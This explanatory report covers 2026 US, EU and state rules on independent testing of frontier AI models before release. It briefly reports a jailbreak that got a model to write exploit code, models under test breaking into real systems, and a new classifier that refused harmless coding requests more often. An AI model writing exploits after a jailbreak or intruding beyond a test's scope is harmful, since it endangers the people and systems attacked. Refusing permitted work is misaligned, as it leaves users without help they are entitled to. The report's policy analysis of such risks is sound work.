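# Government requirements for independent evaluation before frontier AI model releases, and how companies and markets read them

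## What is a pre-release evaluation requirement?

A pre-release evaluation requirement is a rule that obliges the developer of a highly capable AI model to let an outside body test the model before releasing it. No US federal law imposes one, though several bills in Congress would. The closest familiar parallel is drug regulation. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, points to the clinical trials that the US Food and Drug Administration requires of drug companies. The parallel is inexact because a drug company runs its own trials and the regulator checks the data, whereas the leading AI proposals would have someone other than the developer do the testing.

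### The basic terms

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, was one. Because the frontier keeps moving, legislators set a specific threshold and apply the rule to any model that meets it, called a "covered model". The threshold can be based on the computing power used in training, the model's abilities or the developer's size. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes a June 2026 House draft that would apply only to companies that had more than $500 million in annual revenue and had trained the most powerful models.

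An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or whether safeguards can stop it. A tester might give the model a program's source code and see whether it finds a security flaw and writes working code to exploit it.

An audit checks a developer's practices and claims against a standard. Under the same House draft, licensed auditors would have examined the largest developers every six months, with access to records, staff and systems, to see whether each company was following its own published safety plan. An audit can include evaluations, but a developer with a weak plan and a dangerous model can pass an audit by following the plan. A good evaluation would find the danger but would not show whether the company keeps its promises.

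An independent evaluator is a body outside the developer whose findings the developer does not control. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models and publishes its findings, is an example, but it also shows that an evaluator can be independent in some ways and not others. OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic give METR access to models before deployment, and Hatheway notes that the laboratories it works with supply it with computing credits. She makes a similar complaint about the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department office that tests models, because it works by voluntary agreement and describes itself as industry's "primary point of contact" in government. In both cases, the developer may have no control over the findings but can still decide whether an evaluation happens. A binding rule would remove that choice, which is arguably the biggest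 change it would make for evaluators.

Release means making a model available to people outside the developer, as OpenAI did when it released GPT-5.6 widely in the summer of 2026. Mythos is a harder case, because Anthropic gave it to more than 50 outside organisations but withheld it from the public. A rule triggered only by general availability would not have covered Mythos. If the rule also covered internal use, it would have applied while only Anthropic's own staff were using the model. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes one bill, the SAFE AI Act, that calls for tests before internal as well as external deployment.

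### Five degrees of strictness

Proposals for outside review differ most in how much power they give the reviewer over the launch.

| Degree | What the law demands before release | Launch day for the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary access | Nothing | It launches when it likes, with or without outside tests |
| Duty to notify | A filing or a published report | It launches once the document is out; nobody has to agree with it |
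| Duty to undergo evaluation, no power to block | Access for outside testers | It launches once the testers have had their turn, whatever they found |
| Evaluation with blocking power | Access for outside testers | It launches unless the authorities have stopped it |
| Licence for every release | An application and an approval | It waits until the approval arrives |

The US federal government's formal position is that access is voluntary. Executive Order 14409, of June 2, 2026, invites developers to give agencies access to their models for up to 30 days. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, is a clear example of a duty to notify. According to the summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), it would require frontier developers to publish a report on a new model's capabilities and risks before or when they deploy it, with civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day.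 An alarming report would not by itself delay deployment.

A requirement to evaluate models before release can be useful even if nothing formally follows from the result. People who know early what a model can do to their software have time to repair it, and CBN's *Trump Signs an Executive Order that Invites Vetting of Top AI Models* reports that the White House gave this purpose for its own voluntary scheme. A bad result might also drive customers away or come up later in court. But these benefits depend on the finding reaching somebody who can use it, so a confidential memo that the developer is free to ignore does much less. Hatheway argues that review without consequence isn't meaningful oversight. She was objecting to a plan, which some officials favoured in May, to give the government a first look at new models without power to stop them.

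Blocking power differs from a licence in that a developer can release its model if the government does nothing. A shortage of reviewers therefore makes oversight lax under blocking power but delays releases under a licence. Legislators can soften these effects with "deemed clearance", a provision that lets a release go ahead if the reviewer misses its deadline. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes such a provision in a House bill from Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler. The National Security Agency would have 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30 more, after which the developer could deploy it if the government had not finished.

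The proposals also differ in who has the power to block a release. The SAFE AI Act would give it to the Commerce Secretary. According to the Washington Examiner opinion piece *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would have licensed private verifiers monitor the models. If a verifier found a product too dangerous to release, an attorney general could ask a court to block it. That looks like a weaker check, since the government would first have to persuade a judge.

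Licensing proposals also vary in scope. The MONITOR Act would require approval of each model, according to Hashim and colleagues. Representative Pramila Jayapal's framework, which is not yet a bill, goes further. It would require federal approval for high-risk systems and a charter for the company itself to operate, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) explains.

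A regime's legal form doesn't always determine how strict it is in practice. In June the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), essentially forced Anthropic to withdraw them from the market. The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, argues that this and other steps together amount to a licensing regime. A White House official rejected that description, telling Axios that "No such permission is required or granted". Both sides may have a point, since no statute requires permission, but a developer that has seen a rival's products withdrawn may still think it wise to ask.

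### How a rule can matter before it exists

A regulatory signal is a government act or statement that changes what companies and investors expect future rules to be. Bills, speeches and leaked drafts of orders can all be regulatory signals.

Signals affect conduct mostly because of timing. A developer takes months to train a model and prepare its launch, so a company planning a release next summer has to guess what the law will be then. Suppose, for illustration, that a mandatory review would delay a launch at a cost of $200 million. If the company puts the chance of such a rule at 10%, the expected cost is $20 million. If a signal raises the chance to 40%, the expected cost is $80 million, and early testing that would avoid the delay is worth four times as much, even though the law hasn't changed. Shareholders can make the same calculation, so a share price might move on the signal and hardly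 at all when the rule passes.

A company may also cooperate in the hope of preventing stricter rules. But a developer that expects a strict rule in January has a reason to launch in December to avoid it.

How much of this happens is harder to establish. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported in May that the leading laboratories were cooperating with White House plans for review, and saw the need to do so "to avoid more draconian steps". This is exactly the mechanism in question, but the evidence comes from unnamed company sources and the outlet's own summary of their thinking. The same sources also gave a second motive, which was to get defensive cyber tools to the people who needed them.

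OpenAI's conduct in June is better documented but just as hard to interpret. The company limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the administration's request. Its executives said at the time that the voluntary process in the executive order did not yet exist, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*, and they presented the limit as the best path to wider availability within weeks. Sam Altman, the chief executive, told employees in a memo that this was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI acted without a binding rule, but it was responding to a direct request as well as anticipating future rules, and we can't tell from this episode how much each motivated it.

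### Why the question became urgent in 2026

The Trump administration was initially hostile to AI rules. When he returned to office in 2025, Trump rescinded a Biden order that had required developers to share safety test results with the government. In December 2025, he ordered federal agencies to challenge "onerous" state AI laws (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

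On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos and said that it did not plan to make the model generally available. *Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser, nearly all of them without human steering. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tools had hit five million times without detecting it. Mythos also chained several flaws in the Linux kernel to turn ordinary user access into complete control of a machine.

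These were Anthropic's claims about its own product, and a company can profit from a reputation for building powerful things. Still, Anthropic named these three pieces of software and said their maintainers had already fixed the flaws, which gave outsiders something to check. For many of the other flaws, it published only cryptographic hashes, which would let it prove later what it had known without revealing the details before a fix.

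Anthropic gave 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and over 40 more organisations that maintain critical software access to the model so that they could find and repair weaknesses first. It said it would not offer general access until it had safeguards that could detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs. It also published a 244-page model card, a document describing the model's abilities and safety properties. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, this was the first model card Anthropic had published for a model it wasn't selling.

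On the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell summoned the heads of several of the largest US banks to the Treasury at short notice to warn them. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) reported that people familiar with the meeting took Powell's presence as a sign that officials saw a risk to the whole financial system. The Bank of Canada met its own major lenders about Mythos that Friday. Kevin Hassett, the White House economic adviser, described Anthropic on television as "agreeing to hold back the public release of the model" while officials worked out what to do. Anthropic gave a slightly different account, in which it held the model back because its safeguards weren't ready, but under either account no law required the company to wait.

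Anthropic's restraint did not bind anyone else. By early May, Axios was describing OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as a match for Mythos in these abilities. On May 4 the New York Times reported that the White House was considering government review of new models before release. AFP's *White House weighs vetting AI models before public release* (2026), which summarises that report, calls Mythos the immediate catalyst and also lists slower causes: public anxiety about jobs, energy costs and mental health, concern in both parties in Congress, and officials' fear of being blamed for a devastating AI-enabled cyberattack. David Sacks, the White House adviser who had championed deregulation, had left that role in March.

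The change of mind was only partial. Trump called off the signing of one version of the order on May 21, saying he didn't want to get in the way of the American lead over China. When he signed an order in June, the White House insisted that it was not overseeing all new models.

In early December 2026, federal review before release remains voluntary. Six large technology companies have also signed a voluntary accord with Trump and agreed to hire external safety auditors by December 31, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Pressure for binding rules has grown since the summer, when models under test broke into real systems, and Democrats, who favour more regulation, will control both houses of Congress from January. Three current bills, two of them new that week, would let the government block dangerous models, but AP's *Beyond Nvidia,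 Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus on what a final law should contain. Lawmakers also have not settled whether it should override state law. A Senate draft in September would have done so, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), but none of the three current bills would displace stricter state rules. California, New York and Illinois already have frontier-AI laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The European Union also places duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models.

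## What does the US government do before a release today?

Federal officials test many frontier models before release, but only because developers agree to it. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, has agreements with individual companies. In June, an executive order directed the Treasury and the security agencies to set up a separate review for models with strong hacking abilities. Neither arrangement lets the government stop a release, but later in June the Commerce Department used export law to force two models off the market.

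### Testing by agreement

CAISI's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic date from August 2024, according to MeriTalk, and CAISI has since renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities. On May 5, 2026, it announced three more, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the total to five, none of them with Meta.

By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on advanced models that were still unreleased, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement by its parent agency, NIST. The agreements also allow tests after release, and NIST did not say how many of the evaluations took place before release.

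Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed. A released model refuses many dangerous requests, so a tester who asks it to write an attack on a bank's software may learn only that it refuses. With the safeguards off, the tester can see what the model could do for someone who had stolen it or found a way around its refusals. Checking whether the safeguards hold requires a separate test with them switched on.

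Evaluators from other parts of government can take part and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group of national security specialists that CAISI convenes. The agreements also permit testing in classified settings, presumably because some of these specialists can't discuss their work anywhere else.

Outsiders see little of this testing. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the 2024 agreements made no provision for publishing test results. CAISI has sometimes published reports anyway, but De Mooy's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026) says the administration reportedly told it to stop in June.

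### How the executive order took shape

Early reports made the second arrangement sound much stricter than it became. On May 4, the New York Times reported that the White House might vet new models. The same day, Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) described a parallel plan for the Pentagon to lead safety tests of AI systems before federal, state and local governments used them. Two sources called the plan fairly far along, and one said that officials had started on it before Mythos, so the alarm over Mythos may have sped up existing work as well as prompting new plans. A day later, Axios reported that the order under discussion would create a group of technology executives and officials to design the oversight, with a formal government review as one option. Officials had briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on the early plans the week before.

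On May 6, White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett told Fox Business that officials were studying a possible order under which developers would release future models once the models were "proven safe, just like an FDA drug". Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026) and Federal News Network's *WH ‘studying’ AI security executive order* (2026) both reported the remark. Taken literally, it describes an approval requirement under which developers would have to prove their models safe.

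The draft that leaked two weeks later contained nothing like this. Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* printed it in full. Under the draft, developers could choose to give the government access to a model up to 90 days before they planned to share it with other trusted partners. A separate clause specified that the order was not intended to create a licence.

Companies had been arguing about the number of days. Two unnamed sources quoted in Gold and Holmes's *White House postpones executive order on AI* said some companies wanted a shorter period, such as 14 days. A briefing by the lobbying firm BGR, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), gives the same figure and attributes it to "some industry officials". Neither names a company, so although the preference is plausible, we don't know how widely the industry shared it.

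The length of the review window also affects the reviewers' workload. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) cites Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a policy group, who observed that developers had recently released six models in three months. At that pace, if every model qualified and used the whole window, the government would be reviewing about six models at any time with a 90-day window, two with a 30-day window, and one with a 14-day window.

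Officials wanted to do more with each model than before. A former federal official told CyberScoop (*Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security*) that in earlier tests the companies had done "a lot of hand holding" and explained what they expected the model to do. Agencies now felt ready to test the model themselves, which would probably take longer.

Trump called off the signing on May 21, roughly three hours before the ceremony, when some executives were already on their flights. Frazier and Rozenshtein trace the decision to a phone call from David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, who reportedly passed on the industry's fear that a voluntary review could become a licensing regime. Another possible reason, according to Gizmodo, citing Politico, is that the leading chief executives couldn't attend and planned to send deputies. On the other side, Trump's ally Steve Bannon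 and more than 60 other conservative figures had urged him days earlier to make testing mandatory, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly wanted the order signed.

Gold reported in *Trump signs executive order asking for access to new AI models* that senior advisers and cabinet officials met on June 1 and that Trump signed the order the next day. BGR identifies two notable changes from the May draft. The order shortened the window from 90 days to 30 and added the Commerce Secretary to the list of officials to consult.

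Sacks praised the signed version. According to NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026), he answered the fear of an "FDA for AI" by pointing to the order's licensing clause. But the draft he had reportedly helped to stop contained the same clause, word for word, so something else must have made the order acceptable, probably the shorter window.

### What Executive Order 14409 provides

The review comes from Section 3 of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Trump gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA, the Pentagon's electronic intelligence agency) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, which protects civilian networks) 60 days to set up two things.

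The first is a classified set of tests for "advanced cyber capabilities", with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models are covered, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA, among others. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, has a consulting role in designing the system, but Trump did not list it among those to consult on this decision. CAISI may have done more than 40 evaluations, but the NSA has the formal authority.

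The threshold concerns only hacking. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at finding software flaws would not be a covered frontier model under the order, though CAISI could still test it by agreement.

The second is a voluntary framework, which the agencies must design with the developers. It is supposed to let a developer ask whether a model still in development counts as covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and work with the government to choose the "trusted partners" that will get the model early. Early access is meant to let partners such as operators of critical infrastructure repair their systems.

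The 30-day period ends when the developer plans to release the model to other trusted partners. Press reports often describe it as a review before public release, which Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) points out is a misreading. A developer that gave the government a model on March 1 could share it with selected companies on March 31, and the order sets no date by which the public must get it. The order also does not define a pass mark or require the government to reach any finding by the thirtieth day.

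Under Section 3(c), the clause Sacks pointed to, nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. In July a White House official told Axios that the order bars any mandatory federal licensing, but the wording is narrower than that. Officials can't use Section 3 as the basis for a licence, but the clause doesn't affect agencies' powers under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days after the signing. Trump also gave up very little by including the clause, since, as Just Security argues, a president needs a statute to impose a licensing scheme and he invoked none.

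The 30-day limit has a similar weakness. Section 5 gives private parties no right they can enforce in court, so a company could not sue under the order to end a review that ran past the limit.

The Congressional Research Service cautions that coverage depends on which developers take part and that a review could be too short to find the risks. Trump also provided no new money, so the agencies have to pay for the work from existing budgets.

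### The framework due in August

The 60 days ran out on August 1. A few days before, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) said a final version was close, but that it was still unclear how the review would work, what counted as a frontier model and "whether it is truly voluntary after all". The White House then decided to keep the framework secret, according to De Mooy, an AI governance consultant writing on August 5.

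That leaves outsiders with the text of the order and some secondhand accounts, so they can't check how hard the tests are or what happens to a model that does badly. On October 9, *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), from the science policy group Federation of American Scientists, still found no public definition of a covered model and no criteria for becoming a trusted partner. The federation also objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes.

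### The June export order

Anthropic's case is the strongest evidence that review is less voluntary than it looks. On June 9 the company released two versions of one model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking and was available to everyone. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work.

On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to get a licence before any export, re-export or transfer of either model, including to any foreign person anywhere in the world (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). Anthropic's foreign employees also lost access. Americans could legally have kept using the models, but the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers.

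The government had learned of a jailbreak, a way to get round a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had prompted Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic argues in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that this was no cause for alarm, because every other model it tried could write the same code, including several of its own older and weaker ones. Anthropic ran that comparison itself, to defend its model. When Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) appeared, the government had published neither the order nor its evidence, so outsiders had only Anthropic's account of the danger.

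According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, UK AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable's safeguards before launch. None of them found a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Cooperating with the government before release did not protect the company from the directive to suspend access three days after launch.

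#### Was it lawful?

The letter was an "is informed" notice, which the Commerce Department uses to tell one company privately that it now needs a licence for certain exports. The department has sent such notices fairly regularly to firms selling chips to China, as Just Security notes, but never one this broad. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies two provisions the department cited. One is a regulation on military intelligence users in a set of countries that includes Russia and China, which is an odd basis for a ban covering every foreign national. The other is a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

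The harder legal question is whether using a chatbot counts as an export. Under the export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it, but only if the technology itself is released. Someone using Fable sends text and gets text back, and never sees the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work. The department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department could argue that foreign rivals learn from a model by "distillation", which means asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. The *Harvard Law Review* essay finds that argument weak, because the rules on releases to foreigners exempt compiled software even though a determined engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it.

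One customer, a legal technology company, sued on June 23, making a similar argument. The department lifted the controls a week later. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and hadn't needed to.

#### How the ban ended

The controls lasted 18 days. On June 26, Anthropic got approval to restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. According to Tech Policy Press, the approval also covered foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. The department lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1, 19 days after it became unavailable.

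In a letter seen by Reuters and cited by DW, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that he had lifted the restrictions after Anthropic made several commitments, including to detect and address security risks proactively. Anthropic announced a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, but it also refused harmless coding requests more often. The company also promised designated government partners expanded early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, along with help from its engineers and computing power for testing.

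Coercion alone does not explain those promises. Anthropic described them as partly a continuation of nearly two years of joint work. On the day of the ban, it had also said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in statute, and that the ban did not follow such a process. Still, Anthropic was in a weak bargaining position when it offered more access, because its newest products were off the market, and the next developer to receive a request from Washington would have noticed that.

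### The staged release of GPT-5.6

Two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, then asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6. Sam Altman told staff about the limited release on June 24, while both Anthropic models were still offline, according to The Information. Axios described the request as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

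The preview began on June 26, and accounts differ on who chose the customers. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026), relaying The Information's reporting, describes the administration approving customers one by one. OpenAI wrote only that it had told the government which partners were participating. Officials were running something close to a licensing scheme for those two weeks if they could refuse a customer, but not if they just received a list.

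Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI called its own case voluntary, in contrast with Anthropic's. It was voluntary in the legal sense, since the request had no public legal basis and OpenAI broke no law by planning a wider launch. The limits ended in early July, after about two weeks. A White House official then told Axios that decisions on the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies".

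That statement is hard to reconcile with what had just happened to Anthropic, though no public evidence shows that anyone threatened OpenAI. It would be fairly tested if a developer refused such a request and launched anyway, but none is known to have done so yet.

### Discretion and the case for secrecy

Critics from different camps argue that the government relies on its own discretion instead of a published procedure. Frazier and Rozenshtein made this point in May, before the June events. They supported the draft order because they saw the alternative as a system of back channels with terms set case by case, which they called "opaque and essentially lawless", a phrase borrowed from the former White House adviser Dean Ball. Both June episodes fit that description fairly well. But they happened before the framework was due, so they are better evidence of what officials do without a procedure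 than of how the secret framework works.

De Mooy accepts that a security review before release is reasonable, but she wants to know how a developer can tell in advance whether a model is covered, how long a review can last and how to appeal. In the GPT-5.6 case, no outsider could say when the review period had started or what would happen when it ended. She proposes treating a model as cleared when the period ends, unless officials invoke a specific legal power and explain why. She is also troubled that the government has never said how it picks the organisations that get early access, about 100 by her count.

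An essay in Just Security takes this last worry further, arguing that the government and the biggest developers could keep a powerful model within a circle of favoured partners indefinitely, to the benefit of both. The essay appeared soon after the signing, and two cases since then count somewhat against it: GPT-5.6 and Fable 5 both reached the general public within weeks. Mythos 5 fits the argument better, though Anthropic had itself chosen to restrict that model. The essay also quotes a law firm that urged companies to engage "proactively" with agencies to improve their chances of becoming trusted partners. That advice is sensible when the criteria are secret, and it favours firms with good contacts in Washington.

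The administration has barely made the security case for secrecy in public, but it is easy to reconstruct. A developer that knew the exact tests could train a model to score just under the threshold. Test material might also include real, unpatched software flaws or reveal which kinds of attack American agencies fear most. The Congressional Research Service also raises the risk that spies will target agencies holding details of unreleased models.

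These are good reasons to classify the test questions, but much weaker reasons to hide the time limits, the number of models reviewed or how to appeal. De Mooy cites export controls on encryption, under which the government for decades published the key length that triggered a review but kept its assessment methods secret.

The precedent doesn't transfer perfectly, because anyone can look up a product's key length, but a developer can't know how well a model hacks until it has trained and tested it. De Mooy suggests a public screen based on computing power or capability, and admits that developers can get round a computing threshold by improving a model cheaply after its main training. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which already do classified work for the Pentagon, assess the standards for these evaluations.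 This check would work even if the tests stayed secret, and the agencies would keep the final decision.

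## What do the EU, US states and other countries require?

No law in the EU or US states requires developers to get official approval before releasing a frontier model. The EU comes closest to requiring an outside test, but that requirement is in a voluntary code and has two exceptions. California and New York rely on published safety plans and reports, and Illinois adds a yearly audit. China requires public AI services to complete a government filing before launch, but the tests for the filing largely cover forbidden content, and the company can run them itself. Britain, like the US federal government, tests models by agreement.

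### Which models the EU covers

The EU's AI Act has its strictest rules for "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", meaning models at least as capable as the most advanced ones. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable*, the Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). The European Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The Act therefore covers a small company with a very capable model, which the House draft in Congress would have excluded because its revenue was too low.

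The computing threshold may soon cover more models than its designers wanted. The experts who chaired the drafting of the EU's safety code assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. In their 2025 statement, which accompanies the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years and urged the Commission to update the threshold.

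The European Commission's *Article 53* exempts developers of open-source models from some documentation duties, unless the models carry systemic risk.

### What the EU requires before launch

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, developers have had to evaluate these models since August 2, 2025. The article requires them to use state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Developers must also assess and reduce systemic risks.

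The EU AI Act does not require external evaluators. *Recital 114*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, calls for a model to be evaluated "in particular prior to its first placing on the market", with "internal or independent external testing" as appropriate. A developer could reasonably argue that good tests by its own staff are enough. The Commission might answer that outside testing is now part of the state of the art, but it would have to show that this is true.

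The July 2025 Code of Practice is more specific. Companies can sign and follow it to show that they comply with the Act, though the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that they can show compliance in other ways. Meta declined to sign the Code when it appeared.

A signatory must complete a full risk assessment before it puts a model on the EU market. The assessment must always cover four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; large cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. This scope is much wider than that of the American executive order, which concerns only hacking.

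For each risk, the developer defines levels of capability in advance and explains which it considers acceptable. It then tests which level the model has reached, leaving a safety margin in case the tests missed something. Suppose a developer decides not to release a model that can break into a well-defended company network without human help. If tests show the model getting most of the way, the margin might require the developer to treat it as able to break in.

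Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), signatories may proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable. Otherwise they must withhold or restrict the model, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. Signatories apply this rule to their own models, using limits they wrote themselves.

### The Code's outside evaluators

The Code also requires signatories to use qualified independent evaluators in addition to doing their own tests, with two exceptions that could both matter a good deal.

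The first is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one on a given risk. The earlier model must have been on the market before the Code was published, or have completed the full assessment with a report to the EU's AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models. The new model must score no higher than the earlier one on quick benchmarks of general ability and of that risk, and the developer must have no other reason to think it is more dangerous.

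A record-breaking model can't use this exception, but a smaller and cheaper version of an existing one probably can. That seems sensible, since outside testers are scarce and their time is better spent on new capabilities. But developers can disregard minor improvements that don't materially raise the risk, so a series of small upgrades, each compared with the one before, could arguably add up to a large improvement without outside testing.

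The second exception applies when a developer looks for qualified evaluators but fails to appoint any. The search must have started early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days. The developer can then go ahead without them, as long as it counts the missing evaluation as an extra source of uncertainty when it assesses the risk. This resembles deemed clearance, because a shortage of evaluators doesn't stop the release. Without this exception, though, the Code could prevent a developer from releasing a model just because no qualified evaluator was available.

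A developer that uses either exception has to justify doing so to the AI Office, so a half-hearted search would at least leave a record, though officials may not receive it until launch day.

When evaluators take part, developers must give them adequate time, computing power and technical help. The Code describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods. Where appropriate, evaluators also get a version of the model with the fewest safeguards and can see its chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before answering. Developers may not store or analyse the evaluators' test questions without permission, which makes it harder to train a model to pass the test.

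### The report on launch day

Signatories must also send the AI Office a Model Report that explains why they consider the risks acceptable. It must include the relevant test results, any available reports from outside evaluators, and at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The samples let officials see how the model behaved. A low score on a hacking test, for instance, might come from a badly built test that gave the model no fair chance to pass.

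This report is due by the time the model goes on the market. The developer may send it up to 15 business days later if the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith and receives a shorter interim report without delay. The interim report contains the case for release and any changes to the wider risk landscape, but need not contain the full test results.

A developer planning to launch on Monday, March 1, 2027, would have to confirm its general safety framework by February 15, two weeks before launch. If it gave outside evaluators 20 business days, they would need to start by February 1. The AI Office would receive either the full Model Report on March 1, or an interim report that day and the full one by March 22, when the public could have been using the model for three weeks.

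No official ever has to approve the report. The developer can launch as soon as it has done its assessment and met these deadlines, even if no EU official has read the report.

After launch, the developer must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as similarly safe or safer. It can't retaliate against evaluators for publishing what they find, provided they follow some basic rules, and normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. This is an advantage over the American arrangement, in which most test results stay secret, but problems found after launch are found too late to prevent it.

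Developers must also update the Model Report at least every six months for their most capable models, with some exceptions. If they deliberately change a model enough to undermine the original case for release, they must finish a new assessment before offering the changed version. Otherwise, a company could get a weak model through the process and then upgrade it.

### What the Commission can do

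The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the AI Office to evaluate a model when a developer's documents aren't enough to judge whether it has complied, or to investigate systemic risks. Systemic-risk investigations would typically follow an alert from the scientific panel. The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluations. The AI Office has no duty to test each new model.

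The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted on July 20, 2026, sets out how the Commission will work. The Commission can demand access to source code and model weights, and can ask for everything the developer's own employees can see. It can also make the developer switch off logging so that the company doesn't learn what the testers are trying. When it picks outside experts, it must consider whether they share owners, staff or resources with any AI provider, and whether they have had a contract with one in at least the past 12 months. It might well consider METR's computing credits from laboratories in such a check.

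If the European Commission has concerns about a model, Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets it request that the developer add safeguards, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Under Article 101, a developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum is €600 million.

Withdrawal also has a technical limit, because a developer can switch off a model that runs on its own servers but can't retrieve weights that people have already downloaded. For open-weight models, powers that apply after release are therefore much less useful than powers that apply before it.

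The July regulation does contain such a power. In urgent cases, before opening formal proceedings, the Commission may order interim measures that keep a model off the market. There must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act covers, and a prima facie finding (one that looks sound at first sight) that the developer has broken the Act. A frightening test result would therefore not be enough without a plausible breach, such as an inadequate risk assessment.

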